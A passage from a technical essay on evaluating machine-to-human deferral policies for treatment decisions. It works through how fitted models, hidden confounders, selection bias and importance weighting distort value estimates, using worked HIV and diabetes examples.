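| Records of failing patients who switched | 0.5 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Records of suppressed patients on the same pills | 0.7 | 2.40 | −0.06 |

The last two rows are forms of pooling, one across treatments and the other across states. If clinicians always switch failing patients, a larger log doesn't change any of these numbers.

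*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) assumes that an untested action leaves the state unchanged. Its example is a simulated car that loses a point at every step until it gets up a hill. A car that stays where it is keeps losing points, so the assumption makes the estimate pessimistic. The same assumption would be optimistic for a suppressed patient, who would stay suppressed forever on an untested drug. An evaluator therefore has to check in each application whether a default is cautious.

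Priors have a stronger effect when there are many states. If an evaluator adds one imaginary record for each of 100 possible next states, a patient in an empty cell is equally likely to move to any of them, so someone very ill could be among the healthiest patients at the next visit. Even with 13 real records, the data have only about 12% of the weight (13/113). In the continuous version of SLTD, Joshi and colleagues give every state–action pair the same normal prior. Without records, the expected next state is the prior mean, whatever the patient's current state. This affects how SLTD learns when to defer. Joshi and colleagues don't explain how the separate maximum-likelihood model that produced the HIV scores handles empty cells.

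An evaluator can measure how much a score depends on such cells by counting how often simulated patients in the rollouts reach a state–action pair with fewer than, say, 10 records. The evaluator should count deferred and machine-controlled steps separately, and do so for each policy being compared.

It also helps to recompute the value with the worst and best possible outcomes in the thin cells. In the example, a recovery chance anywhere between 0 and 1 gives a gain between −0.15 and 0.15, so we can't tell from this log alone whether deferring helps. Medical knowledge can narrow the range. If doctors are confident that a failing patient is no more likely to recover on the old pills than after a switch, the chance is at most 0.5 and the gain is at least 0.

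### A model of the wrong form

A model fitted to plenty of records for every treatment can still be unable to represent what happened. A common example is a *stationary* model, which pools all visits even though the disease changes over time.

In the toy problem of Joshi and colleagues, the better action becomes the worse one for 8 of the 15 steps. In a simpler version with invented numbers, the better action at each step leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.1 and the worse action with probability 0.3. A human who always picks the better action has an average of 1.5 bad outcomes per episode, and a machine that always picks the worse one has 4.5. If the log has equally many records of both actions at every step, a stationary model estimates the probability of a bad outcome as 0.207 for the action that is worse in 8 steps and 0.193 for the other. It then predicts 2.99 bad outcomes for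 the human and 3.01 for the machine, so deferring seems pointless.

The scoring model in the first HIV study is unspecified, but it probably changed over time, because SLTD scored well above its stationary variant. A rule learned from changing dynamics shouldn't have had such an advantage in a stationary scoring model. If the scoring model did change over time, it avoided this mistake.

Fitted models of continuous measurements often go wrong by assuming a normal distribution. Suppose that after a change of drugs, 80% of patients have a viral load of about 30 copies per millilitre at the next visit, and the drugs fail in the other 20%, who have about 30,000. On a log10 scale, these are 1.5 and 4.5. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. It puts only 57% of patients below 200 copies, instead of 80%, and only 6% above 10,000, instead of 20%. Most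 of the rest fall in a range where the data have no patients.

Whether this makes a policy look better or worse depends on the reward. A reward for getting below 200 copies makes the drug look worse than it is, and a penalty for exceeding 10,000 makes it look better. A two-part model, with one part for the chance of suppression and one for the viral load in each group, would fix this error. To find such errors, an evaluator can simulate one step from each recorded patient and treatment, then compare the distribution of simulated results with the distribution of real ones. Comparing only the averages would miss this error because the normal model has the right mean.

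Hanna and colleagues tested the effect of fitting a model of the wrong form. In their simulation, a point moves between cliffs towards a goal, and its next position and speed depend linearly on the current ones, plus normally distributed noise. They fitted a correct linear model and another with squares and cubes of each measurement but no linear term. As the log grew, the lower confidence limit from the wrong model quickly settled too low. Resampling the log could not correct this, because every resample was fitted with a model of the same wrong form. The error happened to be cautious, and they warn that a limit that was too high would be more dangerous.

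### Fitting the model to the policy under evaluation

A model of the wrong form can't be accurate everywhere, but fitting it differently can make it more accurate in the cases that matter most to the value estimate. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives most weight to the patients and treatments that are common in the log, whereas the exact formula weights the model's errors by how often they occur under the evaluated policy.

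Hanna and colleagues make the same point with a limit on the error:

$$|\hat V-V|\le 2\sqrt2\;T\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\rho_t\,\epsilon_t(s_t,a_t)\big]}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and rewards are never negative. $\epsilon_t(s,a)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the fitted probabilities from the true ones, which is the average of $\log(P/\hat P)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. It is 0 if the two are equal, and $\epsilon_0$ is the same quantity for the starting states. The *importance weight* $\rho_t$ is the product, over all steps up to $t$, of the evaluated policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's. Weighting by $\rho_t$ makes the average over the log equal to the average under the evaluated policy.

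For 15 steps, each with two possible outcomes, a true probability of 0.70 and a fitted one of 0.72, the limit is 5.0 out of 15. The constant is four times larger than necessary. Using the sharp form of Pinsker's inequality in the proof would halve the limit, and using the fact that total rewards can't be negative would halve it again, to 1.2.

Neither version can be computed in practice because both require the true probabilities. Hanna and colleagues suggest replacing the divergence with the average of $-\log\hat P$, which an evaluator can estimate from records. That average includes the natural randomness of the outcomes, so it stays large even for a perfect model. In the example, it raises the limit to 124 out of 15. The divergence is also infinite if the model gives probability 0 to an event that can happen, however rare.

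Hanna and colleagues don't use the formula to correct estimates. They use it to identify when a fitted model is likely to be badly biased, and it leads naturally to a weighted fit:

$$\text{choose }\hat P\text{ to maximise }\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\rho_t^{\,i}\,\log\hat P\big(s_{t+1}^{\,i}\mid s_t^{\,i},a_t^{\,i}\big)$$

where $i$ numbers the patients. *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also argues that a transition model for off-policy evaluation has to take the evaluated policy into account.

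Suppose a model uses one probability of recovery after a drug switch, but the true probability is 0.6 for early switches and 0.2 for late ones. Clinicians made 90% of their switches early, so ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.56. A deferral rule that waits longer makes only 20% of its switches early, so its true average recovery probability is 0.28. Weighting each early record by 0.2/0.9 and each late one by 0.8/0.1 makes the fitted probability 0.28 as well. The weighted estimate is noisier, with 1,000 weighted records giving about the same precision as 155 unweighted ones. The weighted model is also still wrong for every patient, and another deferral rule would need a new fit.

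Weighting helps little when the model is a table with a separate probability for every state and action. Each entry already comes only from records of that state and action, so the weights mainly add noise.

Importance weights often fail for a deferral policy. If the machine always picks the same drug in a given state, a patient whose clinician chose another drug there gets a weight of 0 from that visit on. If clinicians match the policy's choice with probability 0.3 at each visit, the chance that they match it at all of ten visits is about 6 in a million, so a log of 32,960 patients would probably contain no such patient. Hanna and colleagues recommend an ordinary fitted model when the evaluated policy is deterministic, and note that importance weights also can't be used when the logging policy is unknown. Where the weights do work, they can be applied to held-out records to test how well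 the model predicts for the evaluated policy.

### Causes that nobody recorded

All these remedies assume that patients with the same recorded state and treatment are comparable. They aren't if clinicians chose the treatment using unrecorded information that also affects the outcome. Statisticians call such information an *unobserved confounder*.

Suppose half the patients have a severe form of a disease, and clinicians can see severity but the record doesn't contain it. Clinicians give drug A to severe patients, of whom 40% recover, and drug B to mild ones, of whom 90% recover. If they gave B to severe patients, only 20% would recover. A machine without access to severity gives B to everyone.

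| Policy | Recovery in the fitted model | True recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B for all | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gain from deferring | −0.25 | 0.10 |

The log contains B only for mild patients, so the fitted model predicts that B cures 90% of patients. It also predicts worse results from deferring than from using the machine, although the clinicians actually do better. Fitting the model to a log of a million patients would lead to the same predictions. Comparing the model's prediction for the clinicians with their average result in the log would not reveal the error either, because both are 0.65.

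This error is a particular problem for deferral because a good reason to call a human is that the human notices things the machine can't, and those same things make the human's records misleading.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, say that when the logging policy is unknown, it is almost always false to assume that no unrecorded causes affect both the action and the outcome. Clinicians learn things by talking to patients and looking at them, and little of this is entered in the electronic record. In one of their examples, undiagnosed heart failure delays the diagnosis of sepsis. The patient gets antibiotics later and is also more likely to die, so the records can be misleading about the effect of the antibiotics.

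An evaluator can't tell from the log how strong a hidden cause is, but can ask how strong it would have to be to reverse the conclusion. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) limits this strength with a number $\Gamma$. The odds that a clinician picks a given treatment, given the recorded state and the hidden cause, may differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ from the odds given the recorded state alone. At $\Gamma=1$, the hidden cause has no influence on treatment.

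In the example, clinicians chose B for half the patients. If they tended to avoid B where it would have failed, the log has too few of its failures. For a given $\Gamma$, each recorded failure can stand for at most $(1+\Gamma)/2$ real ones. The recorded failure rate is 0.1, so the value of "B for all" is at least $1-0.1(1+\Gamma)/2=0.95-0.05\,\Gamma$, a formula that applies up to $\Gamma=9$:

| $\Gamma$ | Clinicians' chance of choosing B, depending on the hidden cause | Lowest possible value of "B for all" |
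|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 14% to 86% | 0.65 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.45 |

The machine's apparent lead over the clinicians is robust only while $\Gamma$ is below 6. In this example severity completely determines the treatment, so no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough. The true value of 0.55 is above the last row's minimum, as it should be.

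Bruns-Smith also considers a limit $\Delta$ on how far the hidden cause can change the odds of each outcome. With $\Delta=2$, the recovery rate on B would be at least 82% in every group, so the machine would do better than the clinicians whatever the value of $\Gamma$. The example actually needs $\Delta=36$, since the odds of recovery on B are 9 in the log and 0.25 for severe patients. Doctors may find it easier to judge outcomes than odds of treatment. In this example, they could ask whether B would have cured at least 40% of the patients who received A. If not, the clinicians are better than the machine.

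In four small test problems, Bruns-Smith found the value of $\Gamma$ at which the evaluated policy was no longer guaranteed to beat the logging policy. With a limit on $\Gamma$ alone, the guarantee failed at 6 in one problem and below 3 in the others. A more careful calculation, which also limits $\Delta$ and requires the treatment probabilities to sum to 1, kept the guarantee in two of the problems for every setting tried.

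These results assume that the hidden cause is drawn independently at every step, which Bruns-Smith says is unreasonable for much of medicine. An unrecorded chronic illness, for example, persists from one visit to the next. The recorded state then leaves out part of the past that affects later outcomes, which breaks the Markov assumption behind the rollouts. Suppose the machine in the example gives treatment B first and defers to the clinicians if B fails. Of the patients it hands over, 89% are severe, and the clinicians cure 46% of all those handed over. A model that ignores the earlier failure predicts that they cure 65%. Adding the failure to the state lowers this prediction to 47%, but the model would still predict a 90% cure rate for a machine that tried B again, when the true rate is 28%.

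Limits that allow for lasting causes are much wider. Namkoong and colleagues found that even weak hidden influences can bias an estimate by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions they affect. They therefore calculate limits for when a hidden cause affects only one decision. In their sepsis example, they assume that it affects the first choice about antibiotics and that staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. That is plausible in an emergency department but less so in an HIV clinic, where a doctor may suspect at every visit that the patient isn't taking the pills.

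Bruns-Smith compared the two approaches on problems where a hidden cause acts only at the first step. In a grid problem, the evaluated policy scored −0.36 without confounding. The method that assumes hidden causes don't last gave a lower limit of −0.41, while Namkoong and colleagues' method gave −2.39. The methods measure the strength of a hidden cause differently, but Namkoong and colleagues' limit was still unusable when Bruns-Smith gave both the same $\Gamma$.

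Some methods build this doubt into the deferral rule. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) calculates a range for a treatment's effect, widens it to allow for possible hidden causes, and defers if the range includes zero. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*, use limits like $\Gamma$ to learn which cases should go to a human. Work on sharper limits continues, for example in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025). The two deferral methods handle one treatment decision per patient. A sequential policy such as SLTD would need limits that allow the same hidden cause to affect many visits, and Bruns-Smith suspects that useful ones will require new algorithms or new ways of describing the hidden cause.

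## Keeping the data that train the deferral rule apart from the data that score it

The errors described so far can affect any policy, but a deferral rule learned from data has a further one, *selection bias*, also known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. In each state, learning favours whichever of the machine and the human has the higher estimated value, and an estimate is more likely to be the higher one if it is too high by chance. Reporting those same estimates as the value of the rule will therefore usually overstate it.

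### Picking the better of two records

Suppose the machine and the human each cure 80% of patients in some state, and the log contains 10 patients treated by each. The rule gives future patients to whichever cured more of its 10. The better of the two records averages 8.69 cures, so scoring the rule on the same log gives an expected success rate of 0.869. The true rate is 0.80 whichever one the rule picks. If the evaluator scores the choice on 10 new patients, the expected rate is 0.80, because their outcomes did not influence the choice.

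Averaging over many states doesn't remove the bias, because it is upward in every state. With 100 such states, the evaluator would report about 0.869 ± 0.019. A larger log reduces the bias, and with 100 patients in each record, the expected report is about 0.82.

A deferral cost also reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the rule defers only if the human's success rate in the log is more than 0.1 higher than the machine's. It then defers in 20% of states, where the human appears better by 0.26 on average. The expected reported success rate over all states is 0.85.

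The bias makes the deferral rule look better than the machine alone and the human alone, because scoring either involves no choice between noisy estimates. SLTD beat both in the two HIV studies. It could really be better than both, but selection bias can produce the same pattern when the machine and the human are equally good.

### Optimised policies in a fitted model

Mannor and colleagues make the same argument for a policy found by optimising in a fitted model. Optimisation tends to pick actions whose estimated transitions or rewards are too favourable. In their smallest example, two actions each have a true average reward of 0. If each estimate comes from $n$ records and has variance $1/n$, the higher estimate averages $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or 0.056 for 100 records.

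They measured the effect on the mail-order data by drawing random samples of about 1.6 million observations, 1% of the total, and finding the best mailing policy in a model fitted to each sample. On average, the sample's own estimate of that policy's value was too high by about $2.10 per customer, or 6.3% of the best achievable value of $33.59. For the company's existing policy, which they hadn't optimised, the bias in samples of that size was only about $0.12. The existing policy was worth $28.54, so the $2.10 overestimate was about two-fifths of the largest improvement the company could make.

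Their remedy is to divide the data into a *calibration sample* and a *validation sample*. The evaluator fits a model to the calibration sample and finds the best policy in it, then fits a new model to the validation sample and calculates the same policy's value there. The second fit is essential because new rollouts in the calibration model would only estimate the inflated value more precisely.

Splitting the data corrects the score but doesn't improve the policy, which still suffers from errors in the calibration model. With a fifth of the mail-order data used for calibration, the resulting policy was worth about 0.9% less than the best one. A larger calibration sample gives a better policy but leaves less data for validation, which makes the score less precise.

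### Errors that both samples share

Mannor and colleagues note that their remedy works if the estimation errors in the two samples are independent, as they are when each model consists of observed proportions. But if both models use the same wrong functional form, they share the resulting error, and the estimate from the validation sample repeats it.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an extreme case. The benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the maximum itself. A straight line through the origin fits this with a typical error of only 6% of the peak benefit. But the dose with the highest predicted benefit is the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. Even with unlimited data, fitting to any random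 half of the data gives the same line.

The other shared error in their paper comes from *regularisation*, which pulls estimates towards a default where data are scarce. This can also affect a deferral rule. Suppose the machine cures 30% of patients in some state, which the log shows accurately, and the human cures 20%, but each half of the log has just four patients treated by the human. The evaluator adds ten imaginary records to each half, five of them cures. Even if none of the four patients recovered, the estimated cure rate for the human is 5/14, or 0.36, so the rule always defers. The other half has different patients, but the imaginary records raise its estimate to 0.41 on average. The evaluator therefore reports an average gain of 0.11 from deferring, when deferring actually loses 0.10.

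To see how large such errors can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Models fitted to data on 33,000 past refugees, about as many people as in SLTD's HIV data, still predicted employment gains of around 60%. Much of this false gain often remained after the models were refitted to bootstrap samples. They conclude that this way of evaluating the published refugee policies can't show that the policies work, but they don't conclude that the policies are ineffective.

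They also surveyed 55 papers from *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a fitted model. Of these, 35 used the same model that had produced the policy, and only 4 fitted the evaluation model to separate data.

Splitting the data works as Mannor and colleagues describe when the fitted model is a table of observed proportions with enough records of every treatment in every state, because such a table has no functional form to get wrong and no regularisation. Bastani and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should use fitted models for this purpose is too strong for that case. Their warning does apply to a normal model of viral loads, and to any table that adds imaginary records or data from similar states to cells with few records.

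### Tuning the deferral cost and the threshold

Two settings of SLTD, the deferral cost $c$ and the threshold $\tau$, still need values after the model of the dynamics has been fitted. Choosing them by comparing scores is another kind of selection, so an evaluation needs data for three purposes:

| Purpose | In a known simulator | In a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the deferral rule | Logged episodes | First group of patients |
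| Choose $c$ and $\tau$ | Rollouts | Model fitted to a second group |
| Report the final score | New rollouts | Model fitted to a third group |

SLTD's 66 combinations of settings covered costs from 0 to 10 and thresholds from 0 to 1. Joshi and colleagues chose $c=0.01$ for the toy problem and the diabetes simulator, and $c=0.5$ for both HIV studies. They don't describe rescoring the chosen settings on new rollouts or patients. The adapted method of Madras and colleagues had only 11 settings, so SLTD had more chances to score well by luck.

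In a known simulator, this luck comes only from the finite number of rollouts. If all 66 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 2.35 standard errors too high on average. For diabetes that is about 0.2 points, much less than SLTD's lead of 2.7 over the expert policy. Scoring the chosen setting on a new batch of rollouts would remove this bias.

The always-defer check suggested that some of these choices were between identical rules, and the published settings support this. Seven of the SLTD variants in the toy problem and the diabetes simulator did best at $\tau=0$, and six of those deferred at every step. One of the six did so with a cost of 5, although a visit to the bad state in the toy problem loses only 6 points. The software probably deferred when the share of sampled models was *at least* $\tau$, instead of above it, so at $\tau=0$ it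 would always defer, whatever the cost. This doesn't explain the seventh variant, which deferred at only half the steps.

In a fitted model, every setting's score depends partly on which patients happened to be in the log, and the chosen setting may suit their chance outcomes. New rollouts can't reveal this without a model fitted to other patients. In the first HIV study, SLTD's lead over the expert policy was 0.67. If the printed error bars represent the noise in each setting's score, picking the best of 66 equally good settings would inflate the chosen setting's score by about 0.31 on average, not counting any bias from reusing the patients.

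Recent work on offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from logged data alone, treats tuning as an unsolved problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the methods for comparing policies often need tuning themselves; fitting a transition model, for example, requires choosing a model type. They propose ways to choose between candidate models, with theoretical guarantees.

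*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) fits a separate "calibration model" to logged data and uses it only to compare and choose an agent's settings. The model predicts what follows a state and action from the most similar logged cases. The agent's real performance comes later, when it learns in the real environment. A deferral evaluation could likewise use its second group of patients only to choose settings.

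*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies how long buses should wait at stops, ranks settings by the value the learning algorithm estimated at the end of training. When the researchers compared these estimates with actual returns, the settings formed two clusters, and those with low estimates also had very low returns. An estimate from the training data can therefore be good enough to discard settings that clearly failed, even if it would be a poor final score.

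### Does learning from 200 models help patients?

Reusing patients could also affect the comparison between learning from one sampled model ($K=1$) and learning from 200. The results for all four settings are:

| Setting | 200 models | One model | Difference | Two s.e. of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 8.029 | 8.011 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Diabetes | 36.931 | 36.678 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
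| HIV, case I | 14.792 | 9.311 | 5.481 | 0.312 |
| HIV, case II | 8.754 | 6.492 | 2.262 | 0.408 |

(The last column assumes that the two printed errors are independent.)

The difference is within the error for the toy problem and diabetes but far exceeds it for HIV. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the dynamics are more uncertain in the HIV data, and that accounting for this uncertainty matters for long-term outcomes.

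Unlike the other two settings, the HIV studies were scored in a fitted model. If Joshi and colleagues fitted that model to the same patients that SLTD learned from, the 200 sampled models would be centred near that model. A rule based on all 200 would then suit the scoring model better than a rule based on one random sample, even if it were no better for patients. This is an inference from how the method works; the paper doesn't say whether the patients were the same.

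A simple calculation shows how much of the difference this could explain. Imagine many states with one decision each. In some states the human is better and in others the machine, with an average difference of zero. The log gives an estimate of the human's advantage in each state, with a standard error of 0.1. One rule defers if more than half of the 200 sampled models favour the human, and the other follows a single sampled model. Their average gains over never deferring would be:

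| Spread of the human's true advantage (s.d.) | Same patients: 200 models | Same patients: one model | New patients: 200 models | New patients: one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

In the top row, the human and the machine are equally good in every state, so neither rule can gain anything. The rule based on 200 models still appears better when scored on the same patients. In the middle row, half of its apparent lead is real, and in the bottom row, four-fifths is. Using 200 models never does worse here, so Joshi and colleagues may well be right to recommend it. But the 5.481 points in the first HIV study could greatly overstate the benefit.

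Both explanations require considerable uncertainty about the dynamics. If the 200 models were nearly identical, using one of them would produce almost the same rule as using all of them. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the HIV dynamics are uncertain, but it can't show how much patients would gain from a rule that accounts for that uncertainty.

A held-out test could show how much of the 200-model rule's lead comes from reusing patients. The evaluator would divide the patients into two equal groups, learn both rules from the first group, and score them in two models, one fitted to each group. If the lead is about as large in the second group's model, reusing patients didn't produce it. If the lead is much smaller there, reusing patients probably produced most of the published difference. Since a single sampled model can yield an unusually good or bad rule by chance, the evaluator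 should repeat the $K=1$ version with many different samples and average the results.

The evaluator could run another check on the toy problem, because its true dynamics are known. They could shorten the log until the results for one model and 200 models differ clearly, then score both rules in the true dynamics and in a model fitted to the same short log. Comparing the scores would show how much the fitted model exaggerates the difference between the rules.

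### Splitting the patients

With enough data, a procedure that avoids selection bias is straightforward:

1. Divide the patients at random into three groups, keeping all of a patient's visits together because they aren't independent.
2. Write down which values of $c$ and $\tau$ to try, how to choose between them, and what form the scoring model will have.
3. Learn a deferral rule for each setting from the first group.
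4. Score all the rules in a model fitted to the second group, and choose one.
5. Fit a new model to the third group and score the chosen rule in it once, along with the machine alone and the human alone.

The third group should also exclude any patients used to train the machine. If the same patients were used to train and score the machine, selection bias would inflate its estimated value, and deferring would look less useful than it is.

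Patients in the third group can still provide some information earlier. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) permits training on the characteristics of test cases, but not on their outcomes. In a sequence of visits, this permits only measurements taken before the first treatment decision, because later states are themselves outcomes.

Splitting the data makes the final score less precise. In the three-visit HIV example, the estimated gain from deferring had a standard deviation of 0.06 with 200 patients. If only 50 are left for the final score, the standard deviation doubles to 0.12, which is as large as the gain itself.

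When data are this scarce, *cross-fitting* uses every patient's data for scoring but never scores a rule on data that were used to choose it. The evaluator divides the patients into, say, five groups. For each group, they learn and tune a rule on the other four, then score it in a model fitted to the group left out. The estimate is the average of the five scores. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses a similar rotation to choose a setting for its evaluation method. It divides the data into three parts, assigns each a different role, and averages the validation scores over all six possible assignments.

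The evaluator has to relearn the rule for each split of the data. Suppose the rule picks the better of two 10-patient records, as in the first example. If the evaluator makes that choice using all the patients, then scores it on each half of them and averages, the result is still 0.869, because all of the patients influenced the choice. If it instead chooses on one half, scores on the other, and then swaps the halves, the expected result is 0.80.

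Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, found a similar difference for one-off decisions about whom to treat. In eight test settings with known effects, scoring a rule on the data that produced it overstated its value by 6% to 39%. Li used a method that combines a model of outcomes with reweighted data. Fitting only the outcome model to separate data made the error 16% to 36% larger, while relearning the rule for each group reduced the error by 58% to 92%. Seven of the eight settings used the same set of people with different simulated outcomes, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other problems.

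The average of the five cross-fitting scores estimates how well the learning procedure does with four-fifths of the patients. It doesn't directly measure the value of the rule the clinic would probably use, which is a single rule learned from all the patients. That rule will often be a little better because it is learned from more data.

Splitting the data into too many groups can leave a fitted model without data it needs. In the 200-patient example, only about six patients stay on the same pills after those pills fail to control the virus. If a group has none of these patients, its scoring model has an empty cell for the most important comparison. The chance of this for a given group is 32% with five groups of 40 and 6% with two groups of 100.

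A clinic disappointed by the final score will be tempted to change the cost, retrain the rule and score it again on the third group. It would then be using that group to help choose the rule, so an unbiased score for the new version would require patients it has not yet used.

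## Checking the fitted-model estimate against other estimates

Scoring a deferral rule on new patients removes selection bias, but a model fitted to those patients can still have the wrong form, or their records can lack treatments the rule uses. An estimate made by a different method might reveal either problem if it doesn't have the same error.

### Scoring one rule in a simulator and in a fitted model

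The most direct comparison requires a simulator. The evaluator treats the simulator as if it were the clinic and tests how well the whole procedure would have worked there:

1. Simulate a log with about as many patients, visits and treatments as the real one, using a logging policy that resembles the clinicians'.
2. Learn the deferral rule and fit the scoring model with the same code, and the same split of patients, as for the real records.
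3. Estimate the value of the rule, the machine alone and the human alone in the fitted model, then again with rollouts in the simulator.
4. Repeat all this with a few hundred new logs.

For each policy, the average difference between the two scores is the bias of the fitted-model estimate. The standard deviation of the difference shows how far off the estimate from a single log is likely to be. The evaluator should also count how often the fitted model ranks the policies correctly, because a bias that is the same for every policy doesn't affect the choice between them. The same rollouts also give the error in the deferral frequency.

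A few hundred simulated logs are enough to detect any bias that matters. In the earlier example of a patient who stays stable with probability 0.8, fitting the model to 10 transitions gave a bias of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Distinguishing that bias from zero would take about 1,600 simulated logs, but a bias so much smaller than the standard deviation does little harm.

The simulated logs need to be a realistic size. In the three-visit HIV example, deferring on failing patients is worth 0.12 more than never deferring. If clinicians switch drugs 80% of the time, a model fitted to 200 patients ranks the two rules correctly in about 97% of logs. With 50 patients, 24% of logs contain no failing patient who stayed on the same pills, and the ranking then depends on the value the software fills in for that case.

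Joshi and colleagues could have run this test on the toy problem and the diabetes simulator, but for both they report only scores from the true dynamics. Published comparisons of true-dynamics and fitted-model scores are hard to find for any deferral policy.

The diabetes simulator would be a demanding test. With 13 glucose bands, 25 actions and 96 steps, a model fitted separately to each step has 31,200 state–action pairs, so 10,000 simulated days would give an average of about 31 records per pair. The reward depends on exact glucose readings, which the bands don't contain, so the evaluator would have to fit the reward too. Enlarging the log would help distinguish the sources of error, because errors from sparse records would shrink while errors from the coarse bands would remain.

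The test can only find errors that the simulation reproduces. An evaluator worried about unrecorded causes can add one to the simulation by letting the simulated clinician see whether glucose is rising or falling, then deleting that information from the log.

### Reweighting the logged patients

*Importance sampling* works on the real log and requires no model of the dynamics. It gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to act as the evaluated policy would have. Under the combined policy, the probability of an episode $h$ is

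$$p_g(h)=d_1(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t,t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $d_1$ is the distribution of starting states. Under the logging policy, only the action probabilities differ. Dividing one by the other cancels everything else, which leaves the importance weight from the earlier weighted fit, taken over the whole episode:

$$w(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t,t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}$$

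The average of weight times total reward over the logged patients is an unbiased estimate of the value if the evaluator knows the logging probabilities and the clinicians sometimes chose each treatment that the evaluated policy can choose.

For a deferral policy, the product splits into deferred and machine-controlled steps:

$$w(h)=\prod_{t:\,g=1}\frac{\pi_{\text{exp}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}\;\prod_{t:\,g=0}\frac{\pi_{\text{tar}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}$$

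If the human who takes over is the human who produced the log, every factor in the left-hand product equals 1, so only the machine's steps can make the weights vary. This is true even if the evaluator has to estimate that human's policy, because the same estimate appears in the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose the machine always picks one treatment in each state, and clinicians choose the same one half the time. Over 15 steps without deferral, 1 patient in 32,768 gets the machine's choice at every step. A log of 10,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no such patient, in which case the estimate is zero. If the rule defers at 8 of the 15 steps, the clinicians have to match the machine at only the other 7. They do so for 1 patient in 128, or about 78 of the 10,000.

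The gain is smaller if patients differ in how often they need the human. Suppose the rule defers at 12 steps for half the patients and at 4 for the rest. About 625 patients from the first group match the policy, but only 2 or 3 from the second. Importance sampling is therefore least reliable where an independent check would be most useful, for the patients whom the machine treats mostly on its own.

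The method does not work for long episodes. In the diabetes simulator, SLTD leaves about 58 steps to the machine, and at the same matching rate, only 1 day in $3\times10^{17}$ would match. Deferral would also help little in the HIV studies, where the human policy follows guidelines or collaborators' advice instead of the logged clinicians' policy.

Two adjustments reduce the noise. One weights each reward only by the choices made up to that step, so a patient whose record departs from the policy at the tenth visit still counts for the first nine. The other divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the example with 78 matching patients, the number of matches varies by about 9 from log to log, which alone changes the unadjusted estimate by 11%. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this variation but introduces a bias. Hanna and colleagues note that the estimate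 from a small log is pulled towards the value of the logging policy. With a log of human decisions, the estimated value of a deferral policy would be too close to the value of always deferring.

### Correcting the model with real outcomes

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the fitted model's prediction and corrects it with what happened to real patients. Let $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ be the predicted total reward from step $t$ on if the action now is $a$ and the combined policy acts afterwards, and let $\hat V_t(s)$ be its average over the combined policy's actions. Jiang and Li define the estimate for one patient by working backwards from the last step:

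$$V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V_t(s_t)+\frac{\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t,t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t,t)}\Big[r_t+V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. If the logging probabilities are right, these corrections cancel any error in the predictions on average. The corrections average zero if the predictions are right, even when the logging probabilities are wrong. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because either condition is enough to make it unbiased.

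The three-visit HIV example shows how much precision each method loses. The log again has 200 patients whose clinicians switched drugs 80% of the time. The rule defers on failing patients, and its true value is 2.34. One of the fitted models incorrectly sets the treatment effect to zero. The predictions used in the doubly robust rows come from a very large separate log.

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
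|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, correct form | 2.34 | 0.11 |
| Fitted model that ignores treatment | 2.66 | 0.04 |
| Importance sampling, weighted step by step | 2.34 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust, predictions from the correct model | 2.34 | 0.17 |
| Doubly robust, predictions from the model that ignores treatment | 2.34 | 0.18 |

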